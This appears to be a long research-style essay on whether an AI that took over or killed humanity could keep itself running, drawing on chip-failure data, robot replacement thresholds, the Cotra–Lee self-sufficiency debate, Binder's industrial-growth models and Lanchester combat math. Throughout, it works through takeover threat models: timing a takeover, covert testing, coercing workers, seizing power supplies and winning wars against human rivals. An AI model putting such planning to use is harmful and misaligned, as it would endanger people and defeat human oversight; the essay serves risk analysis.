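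An assembly-line worker who sees that the wrong bumper has arrived puts it aside without thinking of this as part of the job. The robots at Saginaw repeated their movements whatever was in front of them. Nobody had written down all the small corrections that workers make, so nobody could program a robot to make them. An AI that removed the workers from a commandeered factory too early could lose yield for the same reason. It would have one advantage over Smith, because it could replace people one job at a time on a line that already worked, and bring them back if the yield dropped.

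The machines have improved since then. The Economist notes that robot arms now usually move along six axes instead of three, and that cameras and sensors guide them. Factories can also give them new jobs by changing the software. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, switched robots from fitting home buttons to installing microchips. Simulations of a robot's work used to fail when the lighting or the shape of an object changed, but large AI models trained on sensor data may solve that problem. Rockwell Automation, an American company, is testing a self-adjusting factory at a small site in Singapore.

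Most factories are still far from running without people. In 2024 there were 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Siemens' plant at Amberg in Bavaria, which The Economist presents as a glimpse of the future, makes 1,500 variants of machine controller. It produces about 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with about the same number of workers.

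## Keeping the AI running: how little industry would do

An AI that replaced its human workers would have to do much more than factory work. Its chips need electricity, and power stations need fuel, inspections and repairs. The chips also need cooling, since under heavy load they overheat within minutes if the pumps or fans stop. The AI would also have to fix leaking pipes and replace failed transformers and worn bearings. It would need robots for this work, and the robots would need their own batteries, motors, joints and chips.

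Some of these jobs can wait much longer than others. One sceptic, arguing online about AI takeover, expected the power grid to collapse within days if nobody ran it, whereas most chips would keep working for years. In a January 2026 post on self-sufficient AI, Cotra lists work that would come later still, such as mining pure quartz, turning it into wafers, building new power sources and preparing for geomagnetic storms. An AI whose robots could keep the power on might therefore put off making chips for a long time, and a longer delay would let it get by with a worse first chip factory.

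### The argument that the AI would die too

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI could lose too, because if everyone died today, nobody would run the power stations or make spare parts. The AI's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, would last about 5 to 7 years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few important companies at each step. Much of the engineers' know-how is tacit, and other organizations have found it difficult to copy.

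AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself. But the AI couldn't be confident of that without trying, and people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. Robots with perfect hands would not be enough, because most people have good hands and can't make a chip. The AI could try to persuade or force chip engineers to work for it until it had learned their skills. But that would require the cooperation of particular people in many countries, which is harder to get than the help of a few people chosen because they are easy to persuade.

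The point about testing holds as long as people still do the work. But if companies automate their own factories and power stations, they will be running the tests the AI needs without it having to arrange them, and nobody will find those tests suspicious.

The argument that dependence on people gives an AI a reason to wait also assumes that the AI plans ahead. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do something similar. A reader of the LessWrong version, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, imagined an AI that seizes computers and power supplies without thinking through the consequences, then later needs a repair when nobody is left to make it.

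Other readers suggested ways the AI could survive. It might find a much simpler way to make chips, or keep some people alive, possibly for generations. It might also start with enough automated industry to give it years to learn the rest. This last reply is the most damaging to the argument, because if everyone died, production would stop but the existing machines would remain, and most of the demand for them would disappear. A data centre could draw on power stations that used to serve a city, and robots could strip parts from everything the AI had switched off.

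### How long a stock of chips would last

Engineers kept unusually good failure records for Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues analysed 19,319 of its GPUs, all installed before 2016, in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). Of these GPUs, 1,127 lost their connection to the rest of the computer and 3,093 had serious memory errors. Both kinds of failure often led to replacement. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 years of GPU operation, so the 4,220 failures come to roughly 4 per cent of GPUs a year. The true rate for the older GPUs was probably somewhat higher, because the 100,000 years include newer GPUs that rarely failed.

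Modern AI chips may fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, GPU faults interrupted training 148 times in 54 days and memory faults another 72 times, according to Lockwood. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts this to about 9 per cent of chips failing a year. That figure counts every interruption as a dead chip, although a restart or a new cable must have fixed some of the faults.

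If the same share of the remaining chips fails each year and nobody makes new ones, then

chips left = starting stock × (1 − share failing each year)^years

The table also includes a failure rate for whole systems. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that 2 to 5 per cent of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. IBM could call in the vendor, but the table shows what would happen without repairs.

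| Failure rate | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent a year (Titan) | 82 per cent | 66 per cent | 17 years |
| 9 per cent a year (Meta) | 62 per cent | 39 per cent | 7 years |
| 2 per cent a month (IBM, low) | 30 per cent | 9 per cent | 3 years |
| 5 per cent a month (IBM, high) | 5 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 14 months |

An AI that could swap a power supply or a network card would therefore keep its chips in use years longer than one that couldn't. These repairs are much easier to learn than chipmaking. The AI could also make its chips last longer by running them slower and cooler, since the Titan study found that reliability depended heavily on how well the machine got rid of heat.

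The calculation assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones, which may be wrong. On Titan, one of the two kinds of failure was most common after about three and a half years. Tom's Hardware reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. Goedecke doubts that the architect knew Google's failure rate and collects evidence that chips last longer. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020. Both are companies' claims about their own equipment, but neither could be true if chips reliably failed within three years.

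Companies often stop using chips for reasons that wouldn't matter to an AI with no competitors. Fortune (2026) reports a calculation that an H100 chip earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The old chip still worked, so such an AI could keep using it until it broke.

The AI might not need many chips either. If a hundredth of the original stock were enough to run it, the stock would last about 49 years at Meta's failure rate and 113 at Titan's. These figures assume a constant failure rate, which is unreliable over such long periods, but the AI would clearly have more time than a 5-to-7-year chip life suggests. Cotra adds that AI systems could at first make more copies of themselves without new hardware, by training smaller models that do the same work.

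### The replacement threshold

Eventually the stock runs out, and the AI has to make new machines at least as fast as it loses old ones. The point at which it does so is the replacement threshold. For robots that build robots,

growth per robot per month = yield × robots attempted per robot per month − 1 / working life in months

The first part counts the new robots that work and the second counts the old ones that wear out. The stock holds steady when the two are equal, which happens when

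threshold yield = 1 / (attempts per month × working life in months)

Suppose, for illustration, that each robot starts building one new robot every ten months, or 0.1 a month, and that robots last 60 months on average. The stock of robots then grows only if the yield is above 1 / (0.1 × 60), or about 17 per cent. At a yield of 90 per cent, the stock grows by about 7.3 per cent a month and doubles in about 9.5 months. At 30 per cent it doubles in 52 months, and at 15 per cent it shrinks.

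Over ten years, the better of the two growing factories would multiply its robots more than 6,000 times, and the worse about five times. That difference would matter a lot to an AI trying to overtake someone, but either factory would be enough for one that only wanted to survive. If the yield were slightly below the threshold, the AI would still have plenty of time to improve the process. At 15 per cent, it would have 82 per cent of its robots left after ten years. Even if it never made a working robot, it would have about 14 per cent left.

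Durability matters as much as yield. If the robots lasted only 12 months, the threshold would rise to 83 per cent, and if they lasted less than 10 months, even a perfect yield would not be enough. A robot that breaks down often can still have a long working life if another robot can repair it. But repairs, mining and maintaining the power supply all take time. If those jobs halved the number of robots each robot could build, the threshold would double to 33 per cent.

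A similar calculation shows that the AI could survive even if its chip production were very inefficient. Suppose it runs a million large chips and loses 9 per cent of them a year, so it needs 90,000 good replacements. At a yield of 2 per cent, it would have to start making 4.5 million chips, which would take about 70,000 wafers a year, or fewer than 200 a day. No company could sell chips made that way at a normal price, but the AI wouldn't need to sell them. It would still have to keep the factory's machines working and supply them with replacement parts.

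The AI would need a minimum amount of each essential good, so a growing number of robots would not help for long if none of them could make electrical transformers.

### Parts the robots cannot make

In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. The first factory would weigh about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up lunar soil, refine it and cast most of the parts from metal or molten rock, while solar cells supplied the power. The designers sketched a machine for making computer chips but thought it might be more practical to send the chips from Earth. They called such imports "vitamins", after the nutrients a body needs in small amounts but can't make itself.

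On Earth, an AI would probably have a stock of vitamins instead of regular deliveries. Suppose each robot needs one processor that the robots can't make, and the AI starts with 1,000 robots and 100,000 usable spare processors. If the number of robots doubled every 9.5 months, the spares would run out in a little over five years. Growth would then stop, however good the yield was. The robots could move processors from worn-out machines into new ones, but their numbers would depend on how quickly the processors failed.

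It is misleading to say that a factory can make 95 per cent of its own parts, because a shortage of the other 5 per cent, its "vitamins", can stop it completely. These are usually the hardest parts to make.

In his interview with Patel, Shulman says he thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could shrink the whole supply chain into a "seed", a small set of flexible machines, something like future 3D printers, that could make the tools to make other tools. The seed might be much worse than today's specialized factories, but it could rebuild an industry as long as it produced more parts than it lost to decay. Shulman compares it to digital storage, which can hold a national library's books without the building.

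He calls this "a very extreme technological demand". But if an AI had several seeds in remote places, it could start a war that destroyed nearly everything else, including most of its own copies, and still recover. Patel compares the seeds to a queen ant, whose workers will die to protect her. Seeds like these would remove the restraint that AI Impacts relies on, but its point about testing would still hold, because an AI that had never seen a seed grow into a working industry would be risking its survival on a design. It could test a small seed in secret more easily than a national power grid, but the test would take as long as the seed took to grow.

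### Starting again from scrap

The sceptic who expected the grid to collapse within days was replying to someone who thought a seed might be very small. That person imagined that everyone had died, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could set up another AI whenever they found another chip and panel, and they could build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels can last 30 years, and there are usable chips in ordinary houses and many more in data centres. Students have built clumsy robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

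The sceptic answered that generators would fail within weeks or months and the AI would run out of power within two months. The opponent pointed out that the solar panel was meant to prevent this. Many home panels shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. The sceptic had not realized that the AI would be independent of the grid, and conceded that it could then rebuild its supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Earlier, the sceptic had suggested that it might take at least 300 to 3,000 years before AI systems could keep producing robots, because they would have few chips to think with and fewer accessible resources.

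The opponent also proposed a slower way for an AI to make chips. Today's factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light because it is fast. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns and are far easier to build, but they are too slow for any company to use in mass production. An AI in no hurry could fill enormous warehouses with millions of them. This might avoid the machine that is hardest to build in the supply chain, but the AI would still need pure silicon and chemicals, and would still have to carry out the other steps between a blank wafer and a working chip.

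The sceptic was probably right to concede the point about electricity, but the scenario makes two other generous assumptions. One is that a single chip can run a human-level AI. If the AI needed a thousand chips, as in Shulman's example, a solar panel and a few car batteries would not power it. The other is that two robots are enough to begin with. Suppose they have the same working life and build rate as in the example above, and fail at random. The chance that the robots eventually die out is then

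chance of dying out = (threshold yield / actual yield)^(starting number of robots)

With two robots and a yield of 30 per cent, the risk of the stock dying out is about 31 per cent, even though it would grow on average. With ten robots at the same yield, the risk is 0.3 per cent. Raising the yield to 90 per cent cuts the risk for two robots to about 3 per cent. An AI planning this would be foolish to start with two, and it could presumably arrange to have many more.

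In a similar discussion, one person guessed that even with 10,000 robots of their choice, they would struggle to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs. Another asked why all 10,000 robots would break beyond repair, and added that millions of unused chips would be sitting in warehouses. The first person thought an AI would want at least a data centre, a power station, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. They thought these would not be very hard to get once AI was running more of the economy, but would be hard to get within a year because there were too few good robots.

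### When machines could do without people

In 2026, Cotra and Lee tried to estimate when AI could become self-sufficient, which Cotra defines as being able to keep increasing its own population after every human had died. The definition covers mines, factories and power stations as well as the AI's abilities, so an AI able to run a power station would not count if people were still running all of them. It is also stricter than survival, since an AI that only replaced its losses would not be growing.

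In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra adds a milestone called adequacy, which machines reach when they can produce anything at all in some part of the economy without people. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody operated them. Adequacy in making chips and power would not guarantee an AI's survival. A factory that made ten working chips a year would be adequate in her sense, but it would not sustain an AI that lost thousands.

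Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree less about intelligence than those dates suggest. Lee would not be surprised if AI systems were clever enough within ten years, but he thinks they would lack bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and applies just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, and he doubts that current robots come close. Robots are also expensive to repair, and nobody will buy one that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor wore out. Cotra thinks today's robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor, as she believes was the case with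 self-driving cars. With better software, the thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids already being made each year could do much more.

Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if good robots existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs would fall predictably, but thought progress on repairs would be harder to forecast. He pointed to Waymo, whose self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, when nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. He also cited Starship, whose delivery robots looked ready to spread everywhere six years ago. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

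Low profit margins slowed Starship, but they would not matter to an AI that had no human workers to fall back on. They matter a great deal before a takeover, because companies will build the robots that the AI inherits, and they will build only profitable ones. Lee expects them to prefer specialized machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, with a person nearby to do the rest. If he is right, the AI could inherit many robots but none that could do that person's share of the work.

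Cotra and Lee also considered how many people an AI would need if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested that a few thousand unskilled workers might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the last 1 per cent of the work is spread all over the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables.

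#### Know-how and other routes

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on this kind of tacit knowledge because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also said that AI systems may become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs, doing a new task badly at first and improving by trial and error.

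Lee wasn't sure the profits would be so large, because chip factories have presumably automated most of their routine tasks already and still need someone on the night shift when a machine breaks. Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply, so there will be strong pressure to build factories faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that many suppliers further back in the supply chain have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those jobs, much as language models learned to write essays and code at around the same time instead of needing a separate program for each.

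Even if Lee is right that a restart would take decades, the AI might survive the wait. After 30 years without new chips, about 6 per cent of its existing ones would still work at Meta's failure rate and 29 per cent at Titan's, assuming the rates stayed constant and its robots could keep the power on. His estimate therefore counts more against rapid growth after a takeover than against survival.

Cotra thinks an AI could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some such technology, and he thinks replacing people might require it, because cells repair themselves in a way that steel and plastic don't. But he thinks it could take decades to develop. Aeroplanes outperform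 birds in many ways, yet engineers still can't build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

#### What would change their minds

Lee and Cotra would both watch humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Lee would look at how many there are, what they can do, and above all what they cost to buy and repair. He would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would like to see a graph of improvements in robot hands, and to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

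Cotra also wants someone to map the whole system that keeps AI running and record which jobs people still do. Such a map would test Lee's view that specialized machines will leave people with the last few per cent of the work. It would also show how many people could die without stopping the AI. She guesses that keeping AI running currently takes tens of millions of people. If it took only a few thousand, an AI might be able to recruit enough people by threats or persuasion.

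## How much waste a growing automated economy can absorb

An AI that only had to stay above the replacement threshold could get by with very inefficient factories, but one that had to outgrow its rivals could tolerate less waste. The amount it could tolerate depends on how fast an economy can grow once it no longer needs human workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tries to calculate this growth rate in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He starts from government accounts that resemble the map Cotra asked for, though they cover the whole American economy and not just the part that keeps AI running.

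### From purchases to growth

Every five years the American government surveys businesses about what they buy and from whom. It combines the answers into input-output tables, which record how much each industry needs from the others. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of aluminium, where one entry covers the electricity and ore that smelters buy and another covers the aluminium that aircraft makers buy. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns. The entries are in dollars, but because the tables separate about 400 industries, they follow physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours fairly closely. Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

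From these tables Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. John von Neumann worked out how to find it. Each industry's output has to cover three uses:

output = goods used up by other industries + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

The von Neumann rate is the fastest that every industry can keep growing by the same percentage each year, with any mix of output, if consumers get nothing. Faster growth requires more new equipment for every industry, and eventually some industry cannot supply its share. A planner can allow faster growth before this happens by changing the mix, for example by making fewer consumer goods and more machine tools. The best mix is very different from today's economy, with machinery rising from 1.1 per cent of output to 17.1 per cent and construction from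 4.7 per cent to 19.5 per cent.

Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work, but that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. A robot's body costs $30,000, and the robot does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost round the clock. A server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred workers. Each industry must buy robots and computing in proportion to the labour it used to employ.

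The result depends on how many hours a week the equipment runs. The growth rates below compound continuously, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate.

| Use of equipment | Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth if robots and computing cost ten times as much | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 0.42 | 1.7 years |
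| Emergency, day and night with normal downtime | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 0.69 | 1.0 years |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. He estimates that poorer ores and replacing fossil fuels would reduce the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.70, and that waiting for buildings and machines to come into use would reduce it further to 0.59, a doubling time of about 14 months. If people consume part of the output, growth could fall to about 0.32.

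### What the tenfold case shows

The two right-hand columns of the table are the model's closest test of brute-force production. A tenfold cost corresponds to a tenth of the yield, so robot makers' yields could be a tenth of what Binder assumes and the economy would still double in just over two years at today's use of equipment. The computing half of the test is harsher than a low chip yield would be, because the economy also has to house and power ten times as many working chips. Outsiders estimate Huawei's yields at 20 to 40 per cent, well within this range.

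In Binder's tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips removes about two-fifths of the growth, although he writes in his article for a general audience that it would not have a significant effect.

More importantly, the test makes only two inputs more expensive: robot manufacturing and data centres, which are 1.4 per cent and 0.5 per cent of output in the central case. The steel mills, machine shops and building sites stay as efficient as they were in 2017, with experienced people running them. An AI that had lost those people might have poor yields there as well, and we can't infer from the tenfold case how fast its economy would then grow.

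Another of Binder's tests shows that the effect of waste depends heavily on which industry is wasteful. He recalculated the emergency growth rate of 0.79 assuming that mines needed more equipment for each tonne they produced. Growth falls only to 0.75 if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining needs 20 times as much equipment, but to 0.23 if oil and gas extraction does.

Switching to solar power would leave even less room for waste in energy production. Binder calculates that an electricity industry built from today's solar panels would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use, whereas the iron and steel industry takes about 18 days. An AI could therefore run its steel mills quite badly without slowing growth much, but every solar panel it ruined would delay growth.

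### Waste in every industry

A model with one industry can give a rough idea of what general waste would do:

growth = output reinvested per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose that $100 of capital (machines and buildings) makes $87 of new capital a year, while $8 of the old capital wears out. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.79 a year, the same as Binder's emergency rate. If half of the new capital turns out to be scrap, the rate falls to 0.355, and the economy takes about two years to double instead of less than one. The economy stops growing only when 91 per cent of the new capital is scrap.

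That high tolerance for waste assumes that nothing goes wrong before the last step. The $87 is what remains after the industry uses some of its own output as materials and parts. Suppose it makes $174 of goods and uses up half of them this way. If a fifth of everything is spoiled, from the steel to the finished machines, total output falls to $139. The industry still uses up $87, so only $52 is left to invest.

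| Share of output spoiled | Growth if only finished machines are spoiled | Growth if goods at every stage are spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20 per cent | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 40 per cent | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 50 per cent | 0.36 | The economy shrinks |

If there is waste at every stage of production, growth stops when about 45 per cent of output is spoiled. The figure depends on how much of its output an industry uses up, and a sensible producer would do better than the table by melting down scrap and catching faults early. Even so, if factories in industries where 95 per cent yields are normal all had yields like Huawei's, the economy would probably not grow at all. Yields that low in a single industry would hardly affect growth.

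Waste costs proportionally less when construction is what holds growth back. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a one-industry model in which new capital starts work only after a delay. Ignoring depreciation,

growth = output per unit of capital × exp(−growth × delay)

If new capital could be built instantly, halving output per unit of capital would halve the growth rate. If construction takes a year, halving output per unit of capital from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the growth rate by about two-fifths, from 0.49 to 0.30. The reduction is smaller because efficient and wasteful producers both have to wait for construction.

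Crude equipment, unlike wasteful production, may help an economy grow. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years will still be running when the economy is a billion times larger, but its output will hardly matter by then. Binder concludes that a fast-growing economy should build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He also finds that American production methods from 1947 would allow more than twice the growth of those from 2017, because the older factories used more workers and less machinery. A steel mill that needs fifty workers instead of five makes sense if workers are cheap to make and rolling mills are not. When he allows for older methods, cheaper machines and the removal of offices and other things that only human staff need, his central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy doubles every four to eight months.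 An AI could therefore expand its economy faster with primitive factories than with the best modern ones, as long as the primitive factories didn't ruin much of what they made.

### Starting from today's economy

All these rates are for an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Binder also modelled the change from today's mix, using a simpler version with 71 industries. Metals and machinery double within months, since the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth needs. Energy is the slowest of the important industries. Without construction delays, its output takes 4.3 years to double at today's use of equipment and 2.4 years at emergency use. Realistic delays increase the 2.4 years to about four. The second doubling is much quicker.

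The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, most of it in industries that a fast-growing economy would need less of. Binder tested whether scrapping or converting some of it would speed up growth. Doing so saved a few months at most, even when he assumed that builders could recover an unrealistically large part of its value.

Only one of Binder's two explanations for this applies fully to a hostile AI, so the result is less bad for a plan built on seized assets than it looks. The first explanation is that most existing equipment makes things people need, and his model does not let consumption fall below today's level. An AI that didn't care about people could divert electricity from their homes to smelters, which would give industry more energy without waiting for new power stations. The second, which does apply fully, is that much of the surplus consists of houses,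 shops and offices, which are of little use for building factories whoever owns them. Binder's estimate of a few months is therefore probably too low for such an AI, though his results don't show by how much.

The AI's timing would also matter. If it cut off people's homes and food while they still ran the power stations, it would lose the workers it depended on. By the time robots had replaced them, much of the transition would already have happened. The planner in Binder's model also directs the entire American economy from the first day, far more than an AI would control by taking over a few plants.

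A smaller calculation of his fits a covert plan better. It assumes that investors put a fixed share of each year's GDP into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests all its output. The new industry matches the old economy in about five years if the share is 13 per cent, and in about twelve if it is 0.1 per cent. For the United States, 0.1 per cent of GDP is around $30 billion a year, so every year an AI would have to repeat the kind of theft that Shulman imagined. It would also need machines that could already reproduce themselves without human help, and would have to explain where an industry approaching the size of the American economy had come from.

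### How far to trust the growth rates

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how long the world's robots would take to double in number if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. The first of its two methods compares the value factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturing adds about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar reduce this to a year or less, because automated factories could run at night and very capable AI could manage them better.

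The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But a robot population growing that fast would need new factories within weeks, at enormous cost, so the paper lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then shortens it to about one year, because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that now goes into making robots. The paper gives this method less weight than the first, and its final conclusion is less precise than either result, with a doubling time for robots "on the order of a few years".

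These estimates agree fairly well with Binder's, but they are not independent confirmation. Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague for suggesting the first method. Both analyses also assume that machines can do every job, and most of the disagreement about explosive growth is about that assumption. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

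*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a set of tasks in which the weakest links hold back the rest, which would limit explosive growth. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That works for a country automating its own economy, but an AI trying to outgrow humanity would need those workers to keep helping it, and they could most easily refuse at the task that still required people.

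#### Whether chips would be the bottleneck

A reader of Binder's first part expected fairly fast growth overall, but had long thought that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips would be the main obstacle to doubling the physical economy, and that doing so every year with current technology might be hard. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could build more chip factories to make up for slow deliveries. The reader was not convinced that extra spending could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and suggested that the shortage might appear after the fourth doubling if not the first.

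Binder's assumptions give a rough estimate of when chips would run short. He assumes a human brain is equivalent to a quadrillion calculations a second, so one of Nvidia's H100 chips could control nearly four robots, and a hundred million robots would need about 27 million H100s. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at the equivalent of 23 million, so chips would not much limit the first hundred million robots if robots got them before other uses. If each robot needed ten times as much computing, supplying a hundred million robots would take nearly 12 years at that rate. Binder's source for the brain figure gives a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so either computing requirement could be right.

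A small share of the cost is also not very reassuring, because Binder's tables treat chip factories as something money can always buy more of. The tables include a machine that only one company in the world can build simply as a price, but in practice its supply may be a limit, like the "vitamins" of NASA's lunar factory. Another reader suggested that the difficulty might apply only to the most advanced chips, which need extreme ultraviolet machines, and that production of older kinds would be much easier to expand. Huawei's experience partly supports this. Its chips have on average roughly a sixth of the computing power of Nvidia's, a handicap the tenfold case leaves room for, but Huawei has not been able to expand production quickly.

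Binder also addresses the learning problem described in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lists the slow improvement of yields in chip factories, along with the setting of concrete, among the delays that even advanced AI cannot eliminate. He assumes that AI could bring difficult plants into full operation about three times as fast as people do. Much of the dispute depends on that number, which nobody has tested. Binder admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that his simpler model might hide a shortage inside a larger industry.

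### Growing against rivals

Suppose two automated economies start at the same size, and one grows at 0.79 a year and the other at 0.56. The first is twice as large as the second after three years and four times as large after six. These are Binder's emergency and current rates, so the slower economy uses the same methods but runs its machines for fewer hours. Waste would have a similar effect. In the one-industry example, an economy that spoiled a fifth of its goods at every stage would be half the size of an efficient rival after two years.

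A late start does less damage in the long run than a permanently low yield, which would make an AI fall further and further behind its rival. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If both sides then grow equally fast, the ratio stays at four. An AI whose production ramp took a year longer than its rival's would likewise end up half as large as it could have been, but it would fall no further behind.

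The AI could offset a good deal of waste because, unlike its rivals, it would have no people to support. Consuming half of the finished output slows growth exactly as much as scrapping it. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. The AI could scrap half of its finished machines and still keep up with that economy. However, people who knew they were in such a race could consume less, as they have in wartime, and Binder expects competition between countries to push them to do so.

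It is also unlikely that the AI would start level. The time it needs to catch up is

years to catch up = ln(rival's size / AI's size) / (AI's growth − rival's growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the AI begins with a hundredth of its rival's industry. Against an ordinary economy growing at 3 per cent a year, it would catch up in about six years at Binder's emergency rate, or about eleven if it spoiled a fifth of its goods at every stage. Against an automated economy that reinvested half its output, the efficient AI would need about twelve years and the wasteful one more than a century. Against one growing at 0.56, the efficient AI would need 20 years and the wasteful one would never catch up.

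A wasteful AI could therefore outgrow a world without automated factories, but probably not one with them. If the AI needs people to develop the robots first, as in most scenarios that begin with human industry, its rivals will have the robots too. Shulman's version avoids this competition because the same AI secretly controls the machines on every side. An AI that controlled only its own machines would have to be nearly as efficient as its competitors, or find a way to stop them from growing.

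## When an opponent survives: quantity, reliability and time

The most direct way for an AI to stop a rival's industry from growing would be to attack it. If the rival survived the first attack, both sides would have to keep replacing lost weapons, and the outcome of the war could depend on which side's factories did this better.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battle in which numbers matter more than quality. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose the AI has A weapons and its opponent has B. Each of the AI's weapons destroys a enemy weapons a month, and each of the opponent's destroys b. Then

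AI's losses per month = b × B

opponent's losses per month = a × A

If A falls by a small amount dA while B falls by dB, the ratio of the two losses is bB to aA, so

a × A × dA = b × B × dB

Adding up these small losses over the whole battle gives

a × A² − b × B² = a constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so the AI can't run out of weapons first. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. The number is squared because a larger force does more damage and also takes longer to wear down. In MacKay's example, a force with twice as many units beats one whose units are three times as effective.

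Now suppose that both sides have equally good weapons, and that the AI starts building 1,000, of which 500 work, while the opponent has 600. The AI loses all 500, and the opponent keeps the square root of 600² − 500², or about 332. If 700 of the AI's weapons work, the AI wins and keeps about 361. With 1,000 starts, the AI therefore needs a yield above 60 per cent to win. It could also start 1,400 weapons at a 50 per cent yield and get the same 700, so brute-force production still works if the AI has enough factory capacity and finishes in time.

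These figures assume that the AI sends only its working weapons. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is its average effectiveness times the square of its total number. If the AI sent all 1,000 weapons and the enemy couldn't tell which 500 were harmless, the average effectiveness would be half, and the AI's strength would be 500,000 against the opponent's 360,000. It would win with about 265 working weapons left, because the duds would have drawn half the enemy's fire. This works only if the defective weapons can still draw fire, so a drone that can't take off wouldn't help.

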